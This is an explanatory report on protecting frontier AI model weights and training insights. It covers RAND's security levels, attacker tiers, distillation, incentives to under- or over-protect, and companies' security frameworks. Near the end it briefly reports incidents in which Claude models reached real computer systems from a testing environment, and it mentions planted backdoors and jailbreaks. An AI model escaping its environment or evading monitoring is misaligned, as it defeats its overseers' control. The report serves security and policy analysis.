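# Securing AI model weights: where competition and safety agree, and where they conflict

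## What does weight security protect, and against whom?

Weight security means protecting an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft, leaks and unauthorised use. A large model's weights can take up terabytes. Anyone who has them, along with a much smaller description of how they fit together (the architecture), can run and alter the model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models' answers. Other developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, publish weights for anyone to download, so the weights of these "open-weight" models no longer need protection from theft.

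Companies have always had a commercial reason to protect their models. The prospect of dangerous capabilities adds a second reason, the interests of the wider public, as the research organisation RAND (2024) pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights*, the study on which later work on security levels builds. The competitive motive is the aim of keeping a company's or country's lead over its rivals. The safety motive is the aim of preventing large-scale harm, whoever would suffer it. "National security" can refer to either motive. A government acts on the competitive motive when it guards a model to keep a rival state behind, and on the safety motive when it guards the same model to prevent anyone from using it to make a biological weapon. A company can act on both motives at once, and neither term implies praise or blame.

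### What a copied file gives its holder

Training is the expensive part. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The weights are the product of all that computing time, data and research, so someone who copies them avoids having to repeat the work. To run the model, they then need only its architecture and enough computing power. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might infer it from the weights file. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. At that rate, the estimated $78 million spent on training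 GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

A stolen copy is also outside the developer's control. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and run filters and monitoring on their own servers. A thief leaves the filters and monitoring behind, and can undo the trained refusals fairly easily with further training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats these two weaknesses as the basic difficulty with any model whose weights are in other hands. Researchers are trying to build models that resist such tampering. In one experiment that the *Consensus* cites, removing text on biological hazards from the training data made a model over ten times more resistant to learning that material later than adding safeguards after training did. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that no one has yet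 demonstrated safeguards that survive determined tampering in the largest models. A company that never meant to release its weights may not have built in any tamper-resistant safeguards at all.

Keeping control of the weights lets a developer watch for misuse and stop it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company found and disrupted operations by spies, extortion gangs and fraudsters who used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. It could do that because the requests passed through its servers. Once weights are stolen, nobody can cut off the holder's access, repair a flaw in the copy or recall it. The holder also doesn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push a company towards care.

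### Attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government security agencies and the information security industry, and drew up a list of 38 attack vectors, meaning routes by which someone might get at the weights. A route went on the list if the researchers found evidence of its use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several testified to uses that had never become public. The 38 fall into nine categories:

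- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI systems
- gaining hard-to-get access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted employees

Spending on defenses against one category of attack does not protect against the others. A company with flawless software can still lose its weights if an administrator takes a bribe, so RAND's scale requires sets of measures that cover all nine categories.

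The experts also judged which attackers could feasibly use each route. RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and each describes a single operation.

| Level | Typical attackers | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
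| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades |

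Each attacker level has a matching security level, which includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL1 should stop amateurs, including more experienced hackers who attack at random. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee. SL5 should stop most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. RAND is less confident about SL5 than about the other levels. It says a system at the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to do so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unattainable for the time being and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. SL5 is difficult partly because customers want the model online at all hours, while every copy that isn't serving them must be completely isolated from outside networks.

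The interviewed experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The top of the scale is therefore based on informed opinion. A company that meets every item on the SL4 list has good reason to feel safer, but it has no proof that a foreign intelligence agency would fail to steal its weights.

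The attacker levels may also be going out of date. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed operations and individuals. In its cases, a political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against many victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such attacks are. AI also does not give a lone hacker a state's legal cover or wiretaps. Still, a defence designed to stop ten criminals now has to account for AI letting them do the work of a much larger group.

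### Algorithmic insights

A company's research produces know-how as well as weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to that know-how. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems at any stage, from designing and training a model to making a finished one cheaper to run.

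Weights are defensible in large part because of their size. A company can keep them on a few guarded servers (SL2 already rules out copies on laptops), and an unauthorised transfer of terabytes is easier to notice than a transfer of a few pages. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave, although RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work. These protections do little for an insight, which may exist at the same time in code, design documents, messages between colleagues and several people's memories, and can be shared in a short conversation. Experts said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or small talk at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

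Their catalogue has 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Most come from the weights study, and six are new, including leaks through former employees and attempts to coax secrets out of people in conversation. The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five levels of attacker. They build on the weight levels, because a company must first protect the underlying models and because weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. A company may reasonably aim higher for one asset than for the other, for example SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. The central method is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that each person sees only what their work needs. Its burden on research grows from light at the lowest levels to heavy at ISL4 and ISL5.

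The evidence for these levels comes mainly from 20 experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025 while ten took part remotely. They gave yes-or-no judgements on whether each attack was feasible and whether a company could mitigate it, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score therefore reflects how many experts thought an attack was feasible, rather than how likely it is to succeed. The experts agreed that their main concern was human intelligence gathering, including through careless talk by loyal employees.

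Weights and insights also differ in what a thief gains. Someone who steals weights can run and adapt the model at once, without doing any research, but has only one model, which newer ones will overtake. A stolen insight still has to be used in building a model, but the thief can apply it to one generation of models after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training. Someone who had stolen that technique before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards far more usable.

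That gain depends on what the thief already has. A training recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, though the thief might sell it to someone who has them. A well-equipped rival could gain a lot, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The study cites DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite reportedly using about a tenth of the computing power. This example is a rough guide at best, because DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and outside analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

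Stolen weights and stolen training insights pose different safety risks because different thieves can use them. A small group that could never train a frontier model might be able to run a stolen one. Most training insights are useful mainly to big companies and states, which are also the parties that developers guard against for competitive reasons. But some techniques for improving a finished model are cheap enough that a small team could apply them to weights anyone can download. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave open the contested question of whether the spread of more general insights would be good or bad for society.

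### The public record

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. However, RAND reported in 2024 that a then-leading model had leaked irretrievably at least once and perhaps twice, citing press coverage of a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

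Several security incidents in 2026 involved no reported theft of weights. In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had gained unauthorised access to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took weights, but that is only partly reassuring for safety, because the contractors had what a thief would want most, a powerful model with a safeguard missing. In October, criminals twice breached Fireworks, which supplies AI infrastructure to other businesses. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that they took billing information,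 datasets and what the company called other AI-related data, but does not mention weights.

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and RAND lists it among the attacks specific to AI systems. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Guards around a data centre can't prevent this, because customers receive the outputs as answers.

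The lack of recorded thefts may offer little reassurance. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and intrusions by capable groups often go undetected for years. A state that had copied a frontier model would also have good reason to keep it secret. The record is better evidence about criminals, who tend to reveal themselves when they want a ransom.

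When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared, some developers had committed to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, roughly RAND's SL3, while others had made no public commitment. The report cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Companies could make some improvements quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years, and private firms lack governments' classified intelligence on threats. The report also put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. On that estimate, a company that keeps its weights safe delays the general spread of a given capability by months, unless developers of open models hold back as well.

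## Where do competitive and safety motives call for different security?

Much of a company's security work would look the same under either motive. Whoever the thief is, it helps to limit who can access the weights, harden the interfaces through which staff and software use them, and have outsiders attack the system and report how far they got. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, asks for all three in a proposal about protecting the country's strategic assets. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which deals with severe risks such as biological weapons, lists similar measures.

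Competitive and safety motives agree most where security imposes little burden. The upper insight levels impose a heavy one. ISL4 brings publication reviews, strict rules on foreign travel and a duty to report relationships, and ISL5 adds on-site living quarters. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly accepted that strong measures were both necessary and burdensome, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the burden in a particular organisation. A company can't settle that question without deciding what it most wants to prevent, which depends on its motive.

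| Choice | To keep a lead | To prevent large-scale harm |
|---|---|---|
| Which asset to guard first | Whatever would help a rival catch up soonest, often training insights and unreleased models | Weights and techniques that would give someone a dangerous capability, profitable or not |
| Which attacker to plan for | Rival companies and states that could exploit what they took | Anyone who might cause the harm, including small groups, the company's own leaders and the model itself |
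| How much to spend | Up to the company's own expected loss | Up to everyone's expected loss |
| What to tell outsiders | As little as customers, investors and the law allow | Threats, incidents and defensive methods, even to rivals, but nothing that helps an attacker |
| Whether to delay work | Only if theft would cost more of the lead than waiting | Until security matches the hazard, unless less careful developers would go ahead anyway |

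Few companies are motivated only by competition or only by safety. A government protecting a national lead in AI doesn't fit either category, because it fears foreign rivals much as a company fears commercial ones, but it also considers losses to the rest of the country.

### Assets and attackers

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that to keep a national lead, algorithmic secrets needed protection from states years before weights did. He said a Chinese developer would gain little from GPT-4's weights without the methods used to produce them, while the techniques then in development could be worth as much as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. The Cipher Brief's 2025 opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* emphasizes models that companies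 use internally and haven't released, again with China as the attacker. The concern is partly military, but also commercial, because Chinese developers could distil a stolen model into smaller ones and undercut American companies on price.

For someone trying to prevent harm, an asset's priority depends on how much harm a thief could do with it. Google therefore bases its recommended security levels on what a model can do. For models that would help people with low or medium resources cause severe harm with biological, chemical or similar weapons, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google doesn't recommend a higher level for these models because it considers the people who would gain most from them unlikely to be capable of a theft at RAND's OC3. For a model that could fully automate the work of Google's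 AI research teams, it recommends SL4, even though this would hinder innovation, because whoever held that model could quickly build far more powerful ones.

This reasoning matches the defence to the people who would use the weapon, so it overlooks thieves who would sell the weights on, such as a criminal syndicate. Still, a safety analysis of this kind can recommend less protection than a competitive one. Google accepts that states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, yet recommends only level 2+ for it, because automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage. That would hardly reassure an official trying to preserve a national lead, since a rival state that stole the model would have it whether or not society adapted.

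Google also treats stronger security as less valuable when similar models elsewhere have weaker protection, and it allows for publishing weights if the benefits outweigh the risks. If a thief can get the same dangerous capabilities from another company's poorly guarded model, expensive new security measures prevent little harm, though a company might still want them to protect its sales.

### Disclosure and delay

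A company that has found a better way to protect weights can keep it as an advantage or share it with competitors. The safety motive favours sharing it, because a copy stolen from a rival can do as much damage as one stolen from the company itself. Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem for this reason and urged developers to work towards common standards. In its current framework, Google says its recommended levels would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them.

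Companies face the same choice about incidents. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do, and the experts put sharing incidents and threat intelligence second in importance. Companies hesitate to share partly because reporting a breach can embarrass them or reveal something useful to a competitor. The national-lead argument also supports some disclosure, but to fewer people. The Cipher Brief piece recommends that companies tell the US government about their unreleased models, so that officials don't learn of a powerful system only after China has taken it. Unlike the national-lead argument, the safety motive would also give a reason to warn a Chinese developer about a flaw in equipment that both countries use, at least if the warning didn't help someone exploit the flaw.

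Delaying training until security improves is harder to attribute to one motive. Gekker and colleagues estimate that an AI company could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years, while SL5 would take at least five. A company that refused to train a model until SL5 was ready would therefore fall several model generations behind. A company concerned only with competition would not accept that delay unless theft looked nearly certain.

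Safety reasoning starts from the opposite presumption, but it doesn't always lead to a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic used to imply that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It has dropped that language and now presents SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept that this collective-action problem is real but think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

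The argument against pausing alone is hard to assess because it leads a safety-minded company to do what a purely competitive one would do anyway. If every serious rival were also bound to wait, the safety reason for going ahead would disappear, but a company that cared only about its competitive position might still look for a way to use the pause to its advantage.

IFP proposes a partial way round the dilemma. The US government would develop the tools, workforce and facilities for SL5 now, but companies would not have to use them until a model's capabilities made it necessary. IFP says that having this option would not in itself slow AI progress. However, full-scale secure data centres alone would cost tens of billions of dollars. Someone would also still have to make the hardest decision, which is when to switch the measures on and accept the slowdown.

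### Why a company may spend too little

A company can weigh its own costs correctly and still leave the public exposed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a security measure costs a company $800 million a year, including the cost of slower research, and cuts the yearly chance of weight theft by 4 percentage points. A theft would cost the company $5 billion and the public a further $50 billion. The measure would then prevent an expected $200 million a year in losses to the company and $2 billion in losses to the public, so a company that counted only its own losses would reject it.

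- Expected gain to the company: 0.04 × $5 billion = $200 million
- Expected gain to everyone, including the company: 0.04 × $55 billion = $2.2 billion

The measure would cost the company $800 million and save it an expected $200 million, so the company declines. Counting everyone's losses, the measure is worth $1.4 billion more than it costs. Some of the company's $5 billion loss might be sales that move to another firm, which wouldn't be a loss to society as a whole. But the harm to the public is enough to justify the measure even if the company's loss is excluded.

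The result depends on figures that nobody knows well. With these odds, the measure pays for itself once the losses included in the calculation exceed $20 billion. The company would buy it if its own loss were that large, or if the law made it liable for $15 billion of the public's $50 billion. If a theft would cost everyone combined less than $20 billion, declining would be right for society too. The example therefore shows that a company's willingness to pay is poor evidence of what a measure is worth to society, but not that companies actually underspend.

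*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) makes a related point with a general model of firms deciding how widely to deploy capable AI when a breach could be costly. If the firm's expected loss is *pL* and outsiders lose *e* times as much, the total expected loss is (1 + *e*)*pL*. In the invented example, *e* is 10, so the firm bears one-eleventh of the loss. The model implies that such a firm deploys at least as much AI as would be best for society, and sometimes more.

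IFP describes a case in which a foreign state plants a hidden backdoor in a model for use in a war, and the developer's profits don't suffer as long as there is peace. IFP's proposal also notes that an American company that invests heavily in security may fall behind American rivals that don't. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a security measure that slows research by 10 per cent. It might hurt one company against its domestic competitors, but he thinks the United States would be better off if they all accepted it, because progress at 90 per cent of full speed with the secrets safe is better than full speed with everything stolen.

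These problems need different remedies. A common standard agreed among the companies would remove the disadvantage of moving first, but they would still have little reason to set it high enough to account for harm to the public. They would need to be charged for that harm or subsidized to prevent it. Gekker and colleagues suggest direct public funding, tax incentives, government purchases tied to verified security levels, and minimum requirements for all labs. They say market forces are especially weak at SL5, where each further layer of security costs much more and most of the benefit goes to society.

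The sources for these claims are not fully independent. RAND's Sella Nevo wrote the IFP proposal and is a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of their recommendations match services sold by Irregular, a security company that employs three of them. The economic logic doesn't depend on who states it, but estimates of how far companies fall short deserve some caution.

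### Why a company may protect too much

A company can also spend more on security than is good for society when a leak would hurt the company and help other people. In another invented case, an $800 million measure cuts the yearly chance of losing a training insight by the same 4 percentage points. A leak would cost the company $25 billion and give everyone else $15 billion in benefits from cheaper and better AI. The measure is worth $1 billion to the company, so the company pays for it, but it is worth only $400 million to society, half of what it costs.

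Researchers disagree about whether real insights resemble this one. A technique that makes medical reasoning more reliable has very different effects when it spreads than one that makes weapons easier to build, and many insights improve AI for good and bad uses alike. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that the spread of such general improvements usually hurts the originator commercially, but they take "no normative stance" on which insights companies should share. In their account, whether to keep an insight secret at all depends on how much harm it could enable, how soon others would discover it independently, the competitive landscape, and the pace and direction of AI development. RAND's levels do not settle that decision, so they are not proof that a company should be secretive.

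Secrecy can also delay defenders more than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the release of weights rather than insights, but its reasoning applies to both. It assumes that sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders, such as software maintainers, each find a substitute for a withheld model after a random wait, which in the baseline averages about 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. After one year of restriction, about 61 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders would have a substitute. Immediate release would give the capability to the remaining 39 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders, so it would help defence more than attack if both groups could make equal use of it.

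Each of the four policies Commey compares, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted publication, comes out best under some assumptions, and he doesn't conclude that release is better. The rates are assumptions, and release would give opportunistic attackers almost the full benefit of the capability because they have hardly any other way to get it. The lab he models maximises its profit minus only a share of the harm, so it may restrict or release more than society would want, depending on which is profitable.

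Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some insights secret for a while. They spend heavily on research partly because they expect to profit from it first, and they would have less reason to fund more if every discovery leaked immediately, though this doesn't make protecting sales a safety measure.

### Can the motives be separated, and does it matter?

Some people would call the distinction between competitive and safety motives artificial, because a lead is itself a means to safety. Aschenbrenner holds that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. Even if a secure lead does calm a race, it helps safety only if its holder is willing to slow down to test and fix a model while rivals catch up. A company that would never do so has only the competitive motive, whatever it says about the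 value of being ahead.

The lead argument doesn't justify every kind of secrecy either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback improves a model's alignment, meaning how well it acts as people intend, as well as its usefulness. If its inventors had kept it secret, they would have gained a commercial advantage, but their rivals' models would have been less useful and less well aligned. A company guarding its lead would want to keep such a technique secret, while one trying to prevent harm would have to weigh safer models elsewhere against faster competition, and might well publish it.

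A more practical objection, that motives don't matter if the measure works, is right only for the shared measures. An access limit stops a thief equally well whether the company installed it for its shareholders or for the public, and nobody should turn down good protection because the reasons for it were selfish. But people with different aims will also choose different measures, because whether a measure works depends on what it is for.

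Two of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are clear cases where safety calls for different security than competition does. Once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, Anthropic says, even insiders with the highest access should be unable to use the models to cause a catastrophe, and the controls should cover everyone up to the chief executive. A company worried only about rivals has little reason to restrain its chief executive, who normally gains by keeping its secrets. But if the fear is that somebody will misuse a very powerful model, restraining the chief executive matters a great deal, because the chief executive might be that person.

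The other case concerns who counts as an attacker. Anthropic would secure its weights against the strongest plausible attackers who are *not* bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers bound by such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. A company protecting its market would still need to guard against a rival that follows every safety rule, and that rival might be a greater competitive threat if customers trust it. A credible agreement could therefore make some expensive defences unnecessary for safety, but the company would keep paying for them to protect its market.

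## What have AI companies done about security, and which motive explains it?

Anthropic has published every version of its safety policy since 2023, with a log of the changes, so its record is the easiest to test against the two motives. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta have also published frameworks, but much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's day-to-day security measures comes from press reports.

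### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic announced on 22 May 2025 that it would release its new model, Claude Opus 4, under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and weight theft (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). The company's policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, and that it wanted to develop and test the protections before it needed them.

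The security half consists of more than 100 controls. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. Limits on outgoing traffic should expose anyone who tries to copy files as large as the weights. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic expected that 5 to 10 per cent of employees would have to work on security or something close to it. Its stated reason for the controls was that a thief could run the model without its safeguards. It didn't mention protecting a lead, although corporate spies are among the attackers that the standard covers.

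The standard also covers activists, criminals, terrorists and state programmes that attack widely without singling out Anthropic. It excludes state programmes that target the company specifically and about ten non-state groups with similar resources. Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A company concerned only with its lead could not justify the exclusion this way, because a state with nothing to learn about weapons from the model could still pass it to a commercial rival.

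On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. In a footnote, Anthropic counts employees as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic still promises robust controls against the rest of its staff. It lists the change as a minor revision (Anthropic 2026), but the excluded employees are the ones best placed to copy the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders with real access, so ASL-3 is weaker than SL3 on this point.

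In its log, Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the weapons danger behind ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a method of consistently defeating a model's safeguards, than through theft, so the relatively few employees who might be able to steal the weights do not significantly affect the risk. But a single employee who posted the weights online would give any number of people an unguarded model. The argument therefore holds only if such a theft is very unlikely, and the policy contains neither an estimate of that likelihood nor a count of the people with access.

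The timing suggests another explanation. Under its own rules, Anthropic could not deploy a model that needed ASL-3 until it had met the standard or found an equally good stopgap, and a narrower standard was easier to meet. Anthropic did not give the launch as a reason, and it said at the launch that it would keep improving its defences against sophisticated insiders, whom the narrower standard left out. If the launch was the real reason, then competition weakened a security promise here, even though it also gives companies a reason to guard their secrets.

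### Anthropic's 2026 revision and hardening

Version 2.2 required stronger security for more capable models. A model that could compress two years of AI progress into one would have required, at a minimum, protection against theft by state-level attackers. Under the policy, if Anthropic could not put ASL-3 security in place for a model that needed it and had no adequate stopgap, it would delete the weights and pause training of any equally capable model until that security was ready.

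Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, kept the ASL-3 protections as a promise that does not depend on what rivals do. It made protection against states part of its recommendations for the whole industry. At the same capability threshold, Anthropic itself now promises to complete ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical development work, and use AI to search those logs for threats and suspicious behaviour.

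The old promise was less firm than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund describe the revision as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future measures and relax them if rivals did not follow. Now it starts from weaker measures and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective protections when it can do so at a similar cost.

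Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He denied that it was a response to high risk from current models or to a recent loss of hope in regulation, and he welcomed the end of requirements that he thought had distorted Anthropic's safety work. Williams and Freund describe one such distortion: crossing a threshold triggered very expensive measures, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. This is a real problem for a company whether or not it cares about safety. The rewrite removed the prospect that Anthropic would be held to an expensive level of protection it had not reached, but did not lower any protection already in place.

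Anthropic's research goals have had mixed results. One project was a small prototype of how the company's main work would run under extreme security, on isolated networks. In May 2026 the company postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on a broad set of ordinary improvements, and it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years (Anthropic, 2026). By October, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it had built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, had postponed the matching physical security, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. A second project produced a working check that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would help expose an attacker who had secretly altered a model to sabotage the company or to use the model for other purposes.

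No published rule required the most disruptive step, a company-wide effort that Anthropic's security team began in early April 2026. It took priority over other work, including research where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left their work on training new models, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer.

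Anthropic gave three reasons for the effort. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its own use of AI agents had outgrown its monitoring, and it was adding infrastructure faster than a security team of fixed size could protect it. Either competition or safety could justify the expense, because Mythos was both very valuable and very dangerous. Anthropic also wanted to stop its own models from hacking out of its systems, which has less to do with rivals. But the effort did not cover the environments in which outside organisations test models, and in July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached real computer systems from one of them. It then paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Such a pause slows a company in a race, but so would the regulation and lost customers that might follow another incident.

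### OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta

OpenAI's best-known tightening of security followed a competitor's success. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had sped up an existing security overhaul after DeepSeek released a rival model in January. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to help build the model. OpenAI allowed only staff admitted to some sensitive projects to discuss them, and required fingerprint scans to enter certain rooms. It also kept some proprietary technology on offline computers and blocked internet connections unless someone approved them.

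None of those measures would have stopped DeepSeek from training on ChatGPT's answers. Rules about who may discuss a project mainly protect algorithmic insights, which a company trying to keep its lead has the most reason to hide. DeepSeek's rise seems to have alerted OpenAI to the danger of being copied, and OpenAI responded by also guarding against other kinds of copying.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) trace the frameworks in which companies state their security goals to the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, after which twelve companies published policies on catastrophic risk. Four of these policies differ considerably in what they promise.

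| Framework | Security promise | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | A "High" standard of security for models with dangerous capabilities; a halt to development at the "Critical" level until OpenAI has specified adequate controls | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) | Levels that rise with capability, from 2+ for help with weapons to SL4 for fully automated AI research | Google presents the levels as recommendations for the field |
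| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) | Security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state thief | No equivalent promise about states |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) | Access for only a small group, and protection against hacking and theft, once a model reaches a high or critical risk threshold | At the critical threshold, as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |

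All four companies say they are acting to prevent severe harm, but most of their conditions concern competition or cost. Google's view that its security levels do little good unless the whole field applies them also gives each company a reason to wait for the others. By referring to what is commercially practicable, Meta concedes that cost may limit protection even for its most dangerous models. Meta has also published the weights of many of its models, so a promise to prevent theft matters only for those it withholds.

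Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54 per cent. The low scores reflect vague commitments, such as the use of "may consider" for important decisions. The researchers also warned that companies that measure risk relative to their competitors could all let their standards slip. They scored all aspects of risk management, not just security, and only what companies had written down, so a low score is not evidence that a company's weights are easy to steal.

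### Defences against distillation

OpenAI has given a competitive reason for one measure that makes distillation harder. When it introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, it chose not to show users the raw reasoning. A model's full reasoning is valuable training material for anyone who wants to build a similar model. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) lists "competitive advantage" among the factors in this decision, along with user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning.

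Anthropic's account has changed as its models have become more capable. Its ASL-2 security standard, which then applied to all its models, used to include a commitment to protect against distillation. Anthropic removed that commitment in October 2024 because models at that level had not reached potentially harmful thresholds. This is consistent safety reasoning, since copying a harmless model endangers nobody, even though it may reduce the developer's sales.

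In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation. *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic now argued for stopping the practice on safety grounds. It said that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous capabilities would spread without them. It added that foreign developers could pass those capabilities to military, intelligence and surveillance agencies, and that the danger would grow if someone published the copy's weights. xAI's framework gives a similar argument about proliferation as its reason for limiting the extraction of its models' reasoning.

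The safety argument is strongest for capabilities such as designing pathogens or attacking computer networks. It gives much less reason to stop a rival from copying a model's skill at writing office software, so a company motivated only by safety could leave most such skills unprotected. Fear of authoritarian governments fits neither motive neatly, because it combines preventing harm with preserving a national lead.

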